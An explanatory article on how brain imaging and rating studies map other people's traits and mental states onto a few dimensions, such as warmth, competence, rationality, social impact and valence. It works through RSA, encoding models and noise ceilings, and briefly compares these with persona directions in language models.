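# How brains represent other people's traits and mental states in a few dimensions, and how this compares with personas in language models

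## What is a "space" of people, and how is one measured?

In psychology and neuroscience, a person space is the arrangement of other people in a perceiver's judgments or brain activity. The more alike two people seem to the perceiver, the closer together they lie. Since about 2014, brain-imaging researchers have reported that a few broad qualities, such as how kind or able someone seems, partly predict the perceiver's brain activity when thinking about that person. Since 2025, researchers who study large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have reported, in what looks like a similar finding, that the characters a model can play differ mainly along a few directions in its internal activity. How similar the two findings are depends a good deal on how each group measures its space.

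A dimension here is any quality that people have more or less of, and a person's position is their score on it. Thornton, in *Using the brain to map our understanding of 'person-space'*, compares the idea to a geographical map. A handful of coordinates might place a person in someone else's mind, much as two coordinates place a town on a map. The best-known candidates are warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, derive them from any social animal's need to find out, on meeting another, whether the other means well or ill and whether it can act on those intentions. Warmth includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and competence includes intelligence, skill and efficacy.

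Once each of a perceiver's acquaintances has a score for warmth and competence, each is a point on a plane. If A scores 6 for warmth and 5 for competence, and B scores 5 and 2, the distance between them is √((6−5)² + (5−2)²) ≈ 3.16, by Pythagoras' theorem. The same formula works with more dimensions, each of which adds a squared difference under the root.

### Two axes from sorted words

Evidence for axes of this kind goes back to 1968, when the psychologists Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan asked undergraduates to sort 64 trait words into piles, putting together the words that tend to go together in the same person. Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, reused the procedure at Princeton University and set out its steps. The researchers first count, for every pair of words, how many sorters put the two into different piles. From these counts they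 compute how dissociated words i and j are:

S_ij = Σ_k (d_ik − d_jk)²

Here d_ik is the number of sorters who separated word i from word k, and the sum runs over all the words. Two words are close when sorters tended to group them with the same other words. Multidimensional scaling then places the words as points, so that the order of the distances between points matches the order of the dissociations as nearly as possible. The researchers try this in one dimension, then two, then three, and stop when another dimension hardly improves the fit.

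The scaling produces a cloud of points with no labeled axes, so the axes are identified last. A new group of people rates each word on some quality, such as how well a person with that trait would do socially, and a regression finds the line through the cloud along which those ratings rise most steadily. Two dimensions were enough for Rosenberg's words. Fiske and colleagues describe a social axis, running from warm, sociable and popular to their opposites, and an intellectual axis nearly at right angles to it, running from intelligent, persistent and skillful to their opposites. They identify the social axis with warmth and the intellectual axis with competence.

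The finding of two dimensions depends partly on the words and partly on who sorts them. Friendly and Glucksberg asked 15 freshmen who had been at Princeton for two months and 15 seniors to sort 60 words, 20 of them campus slang. Two dimensions fitted the freshmen's sorting, but the seniors' needed a third, which Friendly and Glucksberg interpreted as desirability by Princeton's own social standards. *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures* (Connor, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) notes that Rosenberg's team had picked 39 of its 64 words to compare results with Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments on the words "warm" and "cold", so earlier theory had already shaped the list. Connor's team let 2,188 people describe 1,000 profile pictures in their own words. A statistical test suggested 14 underlying factors, of which the team could interpret 13. These included facets of warmth and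 competence, as well as gender, age, race, fitness, stylishness and adventurousness. This does not refute the older result, because photographs prompt remarks about age and clothes that a list of personality words leaves no room for. But it does show that the number of dimensions always depends on the items and how people are asked about them.

### Patterns in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives about 100,000 as the number in a typical dataset. The traditional analysis compares a region's average activity between conditions, while a multivoxel pattern keeps the response of each voxel. Suppose three voxels respond with strengths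 1, 3 and 2 when a volunteer thinks of a friend, and 3, 1 and 2 when the volunteer thinks of a rival. The average is 2 both times, but the patterns differ. In *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025) stress that analysing such patterns requires fine-grained data with little or no smoothing, because smoothing makes neighbouring voxels look alike.

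For thoughts about people, researchers look first in the mentalizing network, the regions that become active when someone thinks about minds: beliefs, wishes and intentions, which nobody can observe directly. The meta-analyses cited in *Human brain network for reading the mind from the eyes* identify three key nodes:

- the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead
- the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the head, with the adjoining part of the superior temporal sulcus
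- the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface towards the back of the brain

The 101 adults in *Evolving brain function and connectivity patterns during mentalizing in children and adults* also showed activity in the temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes. None of these regions is used only for thinking about minds. Guassi Moreira and Silvers point out that the medial prefrontal cortex is also active in studies of economic value and emotion regulation, so activity there alone is weak evidence that someone is thinking about a person.

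### Representational similarity analysis, worked by hand

A warmth score and a pattern across thousands of voxels have no common unit, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between items instead. Guassi Moreira and Silvers explain the idea with two cities. A map of Madison, Wisconsin, can't be matched point for point to a map of São Paulo, but one can check whether the city hall, airport, university and art museum are the same relative distances apart in both.

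*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard procedure. For each item, researchers estimate the activity pattern in a brain region. They then compute a dissimilarity for every pair of patterns, often 1 minus the correlation between them across voxels. They derive a second set of dissimilarities from a theory and correlate the two sets.

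Suppose four people have warmth and competence scores of A (6,5), B (5,2), C (2,6) and D (1,0). These four people make six pairs.

| Pair | Distance in warmth and competence | Rank | Neural dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3.16 | 1 | .60 | 1 |
| AC | 4.12 | 2 | .75 | 3 |
| BD | 4.47 | 3 | .70 | 2 |
| BC | 5.00 | 4 | .80 | 4 |
| CD | 6.08 | 5 | .95 | 6 |
| AD | 7.07 | 6 | .90 | 5 |

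Four of the six pairs are one rank out, so the squared rank differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for the rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89. Nili and colleagues prefer ranks because there is little reason to expect that doubling the distance in a theory will exactly double the dissimilarity in a scan. Kendall's tau, which counts how many comparisons between pairs come out in the same order, gives a lower value of 0.73 for the same table (13 comparisons agree and 2 disagree).

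If these were real data, they would show that in this region, in this volunteer, people who are closer in warmth and competence tend to evoke more similar patterns. This would be a limited finding, first because four people are too few. There are only 24 ways to match the four names to the four patterns. None of the other 23 does as well (the best reaches 0.83), but the correct matching would still rank first by chance 1 time in 24, which is the lowest probability this test can give with four people. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items for such a shuffling test, and their software calls for 20. Researchers can instead test whether the correlation is consistently positive across a dozen or more volunteers, but even then Nili and colleagues suggest at least six items.

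The score of 0.89 also would not mean that both dimensions matter. Competence alone gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the same neural dissimilarities, and warmth alone gives 0.09. Nearly all of the fit comes from competence, which testing only the two-dimensional theory would not reveal.

A theory based on age or fame might order the six pairs in much the same way as warmth and competence do, and would then score equally well. Researchers can separate rival theories by choosing pictures for which they make different predictions. *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis* (Levine and Schwarzbach, 2021) gives an example with ten pictures, some pleasant and some unpleasant, some showing people and some not. For these pictures, a theory based on valence (how positive or negative something is) and one based on animacy predict almost unrelated dissimilarities, with a correlation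 of −0.08, so a scan can show which fits better. The paper also reviews experiments in which the measured space changed with the task. Volunteers who watched clips of animals showed a different arrangement when they attended to the animals' behaviour than when they attended to the species. A warmth axis that appears while volunteers are rating warmth may therefore be partly a product of the rating.

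### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model works in the other direction, from an item's positions to the activity itself. Thornton likens it to cooking a given dish from a short list of ingredients: the dimensions are the ingredients, the activity pattern is the dish, and a good theory is one whose ingredients allow a close copy. For a single voxel and two dimensions the recipe is

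activity = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × competence + error

and regression estimates the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ separately for each voxel.

Suppose that one voxel responds to the four invented people, with 2.3 to A, 1.3 to B and 2.2 to C. The weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 reproduce these three values exactly, which is unsurprising because three free weights can reproduce almost any three numbers. The theory is therefore tested on D, whose response was not used to fit the weights. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.3 for D. If the voxel actually responds with 2.0, the theory has failed for D despite fitting the other three perfectly. Dupré la Tour and colleagues regard this evaluation on separate data as a major strength of the approach, because a model with many dimensions can otherwise look good just by fitting noise. They also use ridge regression, which limits this overfitting by pulling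 the weights towards zero.

Encoding models are more flexible than RSA. Plain RSA uses the theory's distances unchanged, so warmth and competence count equally, whereas an encoding model can show that a voxel responds three times as strongly to one as to the other. But RSA needs no fitting, and it works for theories that consist only of similarity judgments. Both methods also apply to mental states such as anger or planning, for which one well-known account proposes three dimensions.

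Because scans are noisy, neither kind of score means much without a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given that noise. For encoding models, Dupré la Tour and colleagues estimate the ceiling by presenting the same stimulus to a volunteer several times, since a model can explain only the part of the response that recurs. For RSA, Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the ceiling. The upper estimate is the average correlation between each volunteer's dissimilarities and the group mean, which is slightly too high because the mean includes that volunteer's data. The lower estimate leaves the volunteer out of the mean and is slightly too low.

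Suppose a theory reaches a correlation of 0.24 where the ceiling is 0.30. That is 80 percent of the best possible correlation, even though 0.24 looks low on its own. It is also 64 percent of the variance that could be explained, because variance explained is the square of the correlation. Both figures are correct, so a phrase like "most of the way to the ceiling" is ambiguous unless the writer says which measure it uses.

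A ceiling also depends on what counts as noise. If researchers compute it across volunteers, they treat every difference between them as noise, including real differences in how volunteers see other people. A theory can therefore reach this group ceiling and still miss what is particular to each volunteer. Individual differences mattered in an emotion experiment that Levine and Schwarzbach cite from their own work. Each volunteer's own similarity judgments matched activity in the insula, while the group's averaged judgments matched activity in ventral temporal cortex.

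### Principal components

Unlike the two methods above, which start from a theory, principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the data. It first finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If two or three components account for nearly all the variance, the points barely vary in any other direction, so a few coordinates describe them well.

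For the four invented people, PCA gives a first component that explains 68 percent of the variance and a second that explains the other 32 percent. The first component rises with both competence (weight 0.84) and warmth (weight 0.55), so one might call it "generally impressive". The analyst chooses this label and decides how many components to keep.

PCA also returns uncorrelated components, even when the qualities behind the data are correlated. For this reason, Connor and colleagues instead used factor analysis with correlated factors. This matters for warmth and competence because Fiske and colleagues report that the two correlate positively, though modestly, when people judge individuals (the halo effect) and often negatively when they judge social groups. When the correlation is positive, the direction of greatest variance tends to be a general good-to-bad axis. Finding such an axis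 in brains or in language models therefore doesn't by itself show that warmth and competence are the wrong description.

### What "low-dimensional" can mean

Writers call a space low-dimensional in support of three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a few dimensions predict the data better than chance. Nili and colleagues call this "a very low bar", since many models explain some part of the variance in any brain region. It shows that the region carries information related to those dimensions, but many other dimensions might predict the data as well or better.

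A stronger claim is that a few dimensions explain most of the reliable variance. Supporting it requires a noise ceiling and a score close to that ceiling. Even then, dimensions that explain little variance can still carry information. For example, if the variance of 10,000 components falls with the square of their rank, the first ten hold 94 percent of the total, but each of the other 9,990 may carry a real distinction between items.

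Research on vision suggests that this worry is real. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that the variance in responses to natural scenes fell off as a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, with no natural cutoff. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (2025) found over a hundred reliable shared dimensions in people watching films. The encoding model in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66 dimensions to predict responses to pictures of objects, whereas theories of person perception propose two or three.

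RSA can easily miss all this because pattern dissimilarities depend mostly on the components with the largest variance. The 2024 preprint of the visual cortex study accordingly describes RSA as a low-resolution view. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that they could reduce artificial vision networks to fewer than ten dimensions each with little effect on how similar the networks were to the brain. Together with the power law, their result suggests that a few dimensions can produce a good similarity score even if a hundred more are just as real. Thoughts about people may be simpler than the perception of scenes, but a high RSA score for warmth and competence could not settle whether they are.

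The strongest claim is that the system itself uses only those few dimensions. Better prediction is not enough to establish this. Guassi Moreira and Silvers note that a pattern can carry information about a feature without the brain ever using it to guide behaviour, just as a photograph contains the average brightness of a scene whether or not anyone calculates it. To show that a system uses a dimension, a researcher has to change activity along it and see whether behaviour changes too. To show that the system uses only those few dimensions, the researcher also has to rule out the others, which is much harder. An fMRI scan only records activity, but researchers can change activity directly in a language model.

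### Activations, directions and steering in language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which serve roughly the same purpose as voxel responses in a brain scan. At layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 entries. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) average these lists over all the tokens of a response, so that each response becomes one point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space. To find the direction for a trait such as joyful versus miserable, they prompt the model to write in character at each extreme, average the points for each extreme, and subtract one average from the other. They adapted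 this method from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to a character trait in a model's output. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing. If the text becomes more cheerful, the direction has a causal effect on the output, which correlations in brain scans cannot establish. However, the model may not normally rely on that direction, and it certainly need not rely on it alone. Researchers can also apply PCA to the activations of many different characters, and the resulting arrangement is a persona space. Activations have no scanner noise, so researchers have to estimate reliability from fresh prompts, other characters and repeated responses.

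## Along which dimensions does the brain represent mental states?

A mental state such as anger, planning or exhaustion is simpler than a whole person, and a volunteer can consider dozens of states in one scanning session. In 2016, Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton, Juan Manuel Contreras and Jason Mitchell used such sessions to look for the dimensions along which people represent other minds. They found support for three: how rational or emotional a state is, how much social impact it has, and how positive or negative it is. They later called this the 3d Mind Model.

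In the commentary *How the brain represents other minds*, Dubois and Adolphs (2015) explain the idea with an analogy. Someone who has stood on Mont Blanc and Mount Whitney and has lain on a beach in Aruba can immediately say that the two summits were more alike. They don't need to recall the humidity or the chemistry of the air, because a few coarse dimensions are enough for the comparison. But while altitude and temperature distinguish the summits from the beach, they leave out almost everything else about Mont Blanc.

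### From 166 states to four candidate dimensions

Psychologists had proposed many dimensions for describing minds before 2016. Dubois and Adolphs point out that the support for these dimensions came largely from theory and behaviour, so nobody knew which of them, if any, the brain used. Tamir's team took 16 dimensions from existing theories and asked 1,205 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 166 mental states on them.

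Nobody had designed the 16 dimensions to fit together, as Thornton notes in *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS*, and many of them overlapped. RSA cannot separate dimensions that overlap heavily, so the team used PCA to reduce the ratings to four uncorrelated components, which they named as follows:

- rationality: how rational or emotional a state is
- social impact: how intense a state is, and how social by nature
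- human mind: how uniquely human and how purely mental a state is
- valence: how positive or negative a state is

These four dimensions kept most of the information in the original ratings. The name "social impact" covers two qualities that don't always occur together, since a person can feel something intensely while alone.

The team chose 60 of the 166 states for the scanner, aiming to cover the space evenly with as little redundancy as possible. These states were more varied than the few basic emotions usually studied, and included drunkenness, disarray, skepticism and self-pity.

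### What the volunteers did in the scanner

Twenty volunteers aged 18 to 27 from Harvard University's volunteer pool took part. On each trial they read the name of a state and two short scenarios, and chose the scenario that would evoke more of that state in another person. For embarrassment, one pair was "forgetting someone's name" and "laughing and accidentally snorting". Each volunteer saw each of the 60 states 16 times, for a total of 960 trials. Weaverdyck, Thornton and Tamir (2021) reanalysed these data in *The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* and reported an average response time of 2.35 seconds.

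The task had no correct answers, and the researchers were not interested in the choices themselves. They used it to get volunteers to think about each state without mentioning rationality, social impact or valence. Thornton stresses that the volunteers did not know the hypotheses and had little control over what the scanner measured. This reduces the risk that they organised the states along certain lines only because someone had asked them to. Ratings still have some influence on the results, because the four candidate dimensions came from ratings.

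The team then ran an RSA on only the parts of the brain that are sensitive to other people's mental states. For each of the 1,770 possible pairs of the 60 states, they used each dimension to predict how similar the neural patterns would be. Peacefulness and affection, for example, are both positive, so they should evoke similar patterns if the brain represents valence. The team correlated these predictions with the measured similarities and estimated a 95 percent confidence interval for each dimension's correlation by bootstrapping, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data.

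The interval excluded zero for rationality, social impact and valence, but not for the human-mind dimension. Those three dimensions predicted patterns in medial prefrontal and parietal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the anterior temporal lobes, which together make up most of the mentalizing network. According to Weaverdyck and colleagues, valence had the smallest effect of the three in the 2016 data, and the group chose the sample sizes of two later experiments to give a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The small effect is a little surprising, since valence appears in nearly every theory of emotion.

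The failure of the human-mind dimension is weaker evidence than the success of the other three. In a letter about the model, Saxe (2018) notes that a distinction between mind and body had produced robust differences in brain activity in earlier experiments, and suggests that it may reappear once researchers include bodily states such as hunger, thirst and pain. If nearly all the items in an experiment lie towards one end of a dimension, they differ little along it, so the dimension can predict little.

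### Nearly half, or 80 percent?

Thornton estimates that the three dimensions account for about 47 percent of the variability in the true dimensions behind the neural representation of mental states. The estimate is corrected for unreliable measurements and for RSA's tendency to underestimate how well a theory fits, so it is not a share of the raw scanner data.

A simple case shows how such an underestimate can arise. Suppose the brain places states along a single dimension, and a theory's scores for the states correlate 0.7 with their true positions. The theory then explains about half the variance in the positions (0.7² = 0.49). But RSA compares distances between pairs of states, and if the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distances correlate only 0.7² = 0.49. The theory therefore appears to explain only about a quarter of the variance in squared distances (0.49² ≈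 0.24).

In 2020 the group published a larger study that, according to Thornton, pooled four fMRI datasets from more than 113 volunteers and tested 58 dimensions, up from 16. A model with dimensions for rationality, social impact and valence still best explained the similarities between neural patterns, and each of the three was a significant predictor despite differences between the experiments. Thornton reports that together they explained 80 percent of the reliable variance across studies.

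The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the model had become nearly twice as good since 2016. The 2016 figure is a share of the structure that stood out from the noise in a single experiment. The later figure is a share of "reliable variance across studies", which most naturally means the structure that recurs from one experiment to another. Structure that depends on one experiment's scenarios, volunteers or instructions therefore counts in the first denominator but not in the second.

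Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose the similarities measured in one experiment have a variance of 100 units. Of these, 50 are noise, 20 are consistent within this experiment but do not recur elsewhere, and 30 recur in every experiment. A model that captures 24 of the recurring units explains

- 24/100 = 24 percent of the raw variance
- 24/50 = 48 percent of what is consistent within the experiment
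- 24/30 = 80 percent of what recurs across experiments

The same model can therefore score either "nearly half" or "80 percent", depending on the denominator. The real figures also came from different data and different sets of candidate dimensions, so the change in denominator may not explain the whole gap.

The better percentage to quote depends on the question. Thornton interprets the 80 percent as a statement about people's shared concepts of mental states, and for that purpose it makes sense to leave out anything peculiar to one experiment. The lower figure is better for judging how fully three numbers describe volunteers' brain activity in a particular setting.

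### The same state in different people

If the brain's arrangement of mental states is general, it should be much the same regardless of whose anger or peacefulness a volunteer is thinking about. Weaverdyck and colleagues tested this by combining the 2016 data with data from two later experiments, in which 35 and 30 Princeton volunteers did a similar task.

| Volunteers | States | Whose state | Scenarios |
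|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | an unspecified other person | short phrases |
| 35 | 25 | self, a close friend or similar, a dissimilar stranger | short phrases |
| 30 | 30 | self, a dissimilar stranger | pictures |

Each volunteer in the 35-person experiment chose who the close person would be. The strangers were fictional, and the researchers' short biographies described them as different from the volunteer in politics, religiosity, college major and hobbies.

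The method adds a second layer to RSA. For each volunteer and each target person, the researchers first computed how similar the brain patterns were for every pair of states. This gave one table of similarities per volunteer and target, 185 tables in all (20 + 35 × 3 + 30 × 2). They then correlated the tables with one another. If a volunteer's brain arranges a friend's states the same way as a stranger's, the two tables should correlate, even if the friend evokes a different pattern overall. The researchers repeated the procedure in 200 regions covering the whole brain and corrected for the number of tests.

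Tables for different target people correlated positively in medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus, both temporoparietal junctions and the anterior temporal lobes. Tables from the experiments with phrases and with pictures also correlated in most of these regions, but not in the precuneus. In part of dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, tables correlated between phrases and pictures but not across people. Weaverdyck and colleagues connect the precuneus result with that region's role in mental imagery, and suggest that the dorsal medial prefrontal area may help to tell individuals apart.

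These results support a stable arrangement, but they do not further test the three dimensions, because the analysis compares neural arrangements with each other without using a theory of what organises them. The statistical test also shows only whether the average correlation exceeds zero, so a small correlation could pass even if the arrangements differed considerably between target people.

Some of the agreement between the experiments with phrases and those with pictures may come from a shared word. All three experiments showed the name of the state at the top of the screen, and the period that the researchers analysed began with that prompt. A volunteer who saw a picture of a sunrise and one who read about a sunrise had both read the word "peacefulness". The agreement appeared in regions that deal with other minds, which makes a purely visual explanation unlikely but does not separate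 thinking about a state from understanding its name. An experiment that used only pictures and never named the state would be a better test.

In *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019) applied the group's results for mental states to whole people. They reconstructed the brain activity patterns for famous people from the patterns for mental states.

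### Emotions that volunteers have to infer

In everyday life, people usually have to infer another person's emotion from what has happened. Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, studied this kind of inference with 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one story, Dana, whose parents have always refused to get a puppy, hears barking from the garage. In another, Naomi has been falling behind at work, and the day after the company announces job cuts, her boss asks her to come in and close the door. A separate group of online readers chose among 20 labels and picked the intended emotion for 65 percent of the stories, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing.

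Skerry and Saxe scanned twenty-two volunteers as they read the stories. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, on brain activity from some stories and tested it on activity from others. It identified the emotion more often than chance in every mentalizing region they examined. Because the stories for each emotion shared little else, the patterns must have carried some information more abstract than the events themselves.

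To find out what that information was, Skerry and Saxe compared three descriptions of the stories. The simplest used ratings of valence and arousal (how activated the character would feel). Another used six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The most detailed used 38 features of the situation, such as whether someone had caused it on purpose. These features came from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by the way people interpret events. A classifier using only the 38 ratings identified the emotion in 57 percent of the stories, not far below the 65 percent that people identified, and did reliably better than classifiers using either of the other descriptions.

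The 38 features also matched the brain data best, more closely than the six basic emotions or valence and arousal in both the dorsal and middle parts of medial prefrontal cortex. The similarities they predicted had a Kendall's tau of 0.28 with the group's neural similarities in the dorsal part and 0.21 in the middle part. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.28 means that 64 percent of pairs of similarities were in the same order in the predictions and in the brain data, compared with 50 percent by chance.

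A theory with 38 features doesn't automatically beat one with two, because plain RSA fits no weights, and irrelevant features lower the correlation. Suppose that two independent features completely determine the squared distances between emotions. A theory with exactly those two features would have a correlation of 1. Adding 36 irrelevant features with the same spread would reduce the correlation to about √(2/38) = 0.23. A longer list may still help when several of its questions overlap, because errors in individual ratings tend to average out.

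Skerry and Saxe also tested whether the 38 features performed better only because they distinguished the 20 emotions well. They compared the features with a model in which all emotions are equally different from each other, and with one that based the similarities between emotions on the mistakes people made when labelling the stories. The features outperformed both models in medial prefrontal cortex. They also outperformed a model based on how often each word appeared. Their advantage therefore seems to come from capturing which emotions resemble each other, and how closely.

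This is good evidence that valence and arousal are not enough. It is much weaker evidence against the 3d Mind Model, which was not among the models compared and has a rationality dimension that the two-dimensional model lacks. Also, all of Skerry and Saxe's states were emotions, whereas the 60 states in the 2016 experiment included skepticism, so rationality could vary more there.

The 38 features did better than the two simpler descriptions, but 38 is the number of questions the raters answered, not necessarily the number of dimensions. Some of the questions, such as those about pleasantness and about whether an event suits the character's goals, are about much the same thing. A few components might summarise the answers quite well, just as four summarised the 16 ratings in the study by Tamir's team. Skerry and Saxe describe people's knowledge of emotions as high-dimensional, and they may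 be right, but their comparison shows only that this knowledge contains more than the two simpler descriptions capture.

### Beliefs, and the evidence for them

Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs*, studied features of beliefs that a list of emotions can hardly capture, such as the evidence behind them. Volunteers listened to 40 stories in which a character comes to believe something. In one version of a story, a woman concludes that there is a wolf outside because she sees large, fresh paw prints in good light. In other versions, she reaches the same conclusion after seeing old markings in dim light, hearing a growl, or hearing about the paw prints from a friend. Half the stories ended in a belief that would make the character happy, such as that she was getting a puppy for her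 birthday.

After each story volunteers said whether the character felt happy or sad, so nothing in the task called for a verdict on the evidence. The researchers then trained classifiers on the activity recorded while the volunteers heard about the evidence, and tested them on stories from a part of the session that they had held back. With two categories, guessing gives 50 percent. Data from 17 volunteers gave these results:

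| Difference between stories | Region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| strong or weak evidence | right temporoparietal junction | 56% |
| strong or weak evidence | right middle superior temporal sulcus | 58% |
| evidence seen or heard | left temporoparietal junction | 59% |
| evidence seen or heard | right temporoparietal junction | 55% |
| happy or sad outcome | ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 57% |
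| heard directly or by report | no region | near chance |

The accuracies are low, and the results for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and for seen or heard evidence in the right temporoparietal junction became marginal after correction for the number of tests. The result for the strength of evidence has further support, because the more convincing independent raters found the evidence in a story, the more often the classifier labelled it as strong from activity in the right temporoparietal junction (a correlation of 0.29). None of 14 language regions distinguished any of these kinds of story, so wording alone is less likely to explain the results.

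Koster-Hale and colleagues then reanalysed an older experiment in which 20 other volunteers made moral judgments. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar. The container is labelled as sugar in one version and has no label in the other. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction again distinguished justified from unjustified beliefs, with 54 percent accuracy. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus did not, at 47 percent, so the earlier result there may have been a fluke. Since the right temporoparietal junction showed a small effect in both experiments, which used different stories and tasks, it is reasonably likely that the region carries information about how well other people's beliefs are justified.

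Saxe, a co-author of this study, treats it as support for the 3d Mind Model. Both lines of research implicated the same regions, and both found valence and something like "rationality or justification". They do agree on valence, and Koster-Hale and colleagues note that the pleasantness of the experience explained the patterns in medial prefrontal cortex better than anything else in Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories. But valence can be the best single predictor of a region's patterns and still leave much about them unexplained.

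The agreement on rationality is looser, because rationality in the 3d Mind Model distinguishes kinds of state (contemplation is more rational than lust), while justification concerns how a character came to hold a particular belief. The woman who saw fresh paw prints and the woman who saw faint ones both hold a belief, so a model that gives each kind of state one position puts them at the same point, but the right temporoparietal junction apparently distinguishes them.

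Saxe goes further in criticizing the model because nobody can predict what a person will do without knowing what the person's beliefs and desires are about. A distance along a line can represent the difference between feeling playful and feeling serious, but Saxe argues that it cannot represent the difference between "wanting the ball" and "wanting to go to the ball." Context is a similar problem. The model predicts that an anxious friend is more likely to feel sluggish later than energetic, but this would be a poor guess about a friend who was anxious before a lecture that went very well.

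Three coordinates cannot hold this kind of information. Saxe extends the argument to vector-space models generally, which is more doubtful, because language models represent who wants what in vectors with thousands of entries and answer questions about it. The argument does show that even an accurate map of kinds of mental state is only part of what a brain needs to understand someone's mind.

### Dimensions that nobody asked about

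PCA can combine the ratings that researchers collect, but it cannot find a quality that none of those ratings measures. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* that when experimenters choose the words for a rating task, they limit the dimensions that can emerge. If none of the 16 original dimensions had concerned valence, the 2016 experiment could not have found a valence component, even if the brain responded strongly to valence.

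The number of dimensions a study finds can depend heavily on its method, as Lin and colleagues illustrate with two studies of the emotions people feel, both using the same 2,185 short videos. Cowen and Keltner had viewers choose among 34 emotion categories and kept every statistically reliable dimension, even those that explained very little. They found 27. Han and Adolphs had viewers give ratings on 28 continuous scales and kept the dimensions that explained most of the variance. They found three: valence, arousal and one they called generalizability. Lin and colleagues, whose team includes both Han and Adolphs, consider both approaches defensible. People reliably make 27 distinctions, but three dimensions account for most of their answers. Lin and colleagues cite the three dimensions of mental states as another case in which the number depends partly on such choices.

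The best defense of the 3d Mind Model is the 2020 analysis, which added 42 candidate dimensions to the original 16 and found that none displaced rationality, social impact and valence. The group also tested the model on two measures that don't require anyone to rate a named quality. One was people's direct judgments of how similar two mental states are. The other came from fastText, a program that gives each word a position based on the words it occurs with in large amounts of text. Each of the three dimensions predicted the similarities in both measures.

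This answers the objection that the dimensions exist only in the rating task. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a significant prediction can leave most of the variation unexplained, and even the 58 candidates came from people's ideas about minds. The 80 percent figure is better evidence of completeness, because a ceiling calculated from the scans does not depend on which dimensions the researchers thought of. It therefore limits how much a missing dimension could add to the structure that the studies share. But the limit applies only to the states that volunteers saw. If no experiment includes hunger or pain, a dimension that separates bodily states from mental ones could be important in the brain but hardly affect the ceiling.

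Other researchers who study the same regions have named their dimensions differently. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* reports contributions from social desirability, affect and language, and suggests that social desirability may be related to the 3d Mind Model's social impact. The two are not obviously the same by definition, since rage has high social impact but is hardly likable. Desirability seems at least as close to valence. For comparisons with other minds or machines, the scores that items receive on a dimension are a safer guide than its name.

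The choice of volunteers may matter as much as the choice of questions. The 2016 volunteers came from Harvard, and Saxe observes that theories about the mind vary considerably between cultures. Saxe also notes that the three dimensions leave out loyalty and divinity, which many people consider important in judging a person's character or state of mind. Thornton, Wolf and colleagues have since extended the model to other modern cultures and to historical ones in *The 3d Mind Model Characterizes How People Understand Mental States*, which addresses the worry that the dimensions apply only to American students. But a culture could use all three dimensions and a further one, which studies would find only by including states and questions that its members consider important.

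## Do brain patterns for known people follow warmth and competence?

A mental state such as anger is much the same whoever feels it, but people differ from one another in far more ways. Someone who thinks of a friend may recall a face, a voice and years of shared history along with the friend's character. This makes it harder to tell whether a few trait dimensions organise brain activity about people. Studies can avoid the effect of shared history by asking participants to think about invented people.

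### Four invented characters

Hassabis, Spreng and colleagues (2014), in *Imagine all the people*, taught volunteers about four fictional characters, then scanned the volunteers' brains while they imagined how each character would behave. The characters covered every combination of high and low agreeableness and extraversion, two of the "Big Five" personality traits. According to OnFiction's *mental models* (2015), each character had a name, a photograph and 12 descriptive statements, such as "is outgoing, sociable" for an extravert or "can be cold and aloof" for a disagreeable character.

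In the scanner, volunteers read a place, an event and a name, such as a bar, a spilled drink and Dave. They imagined what Dave would do, then rated how vivid the scene was and how confident they were that they had portrayed Dave accurately. The screen didn't show Dave's traits, so volunteers had to recall them.

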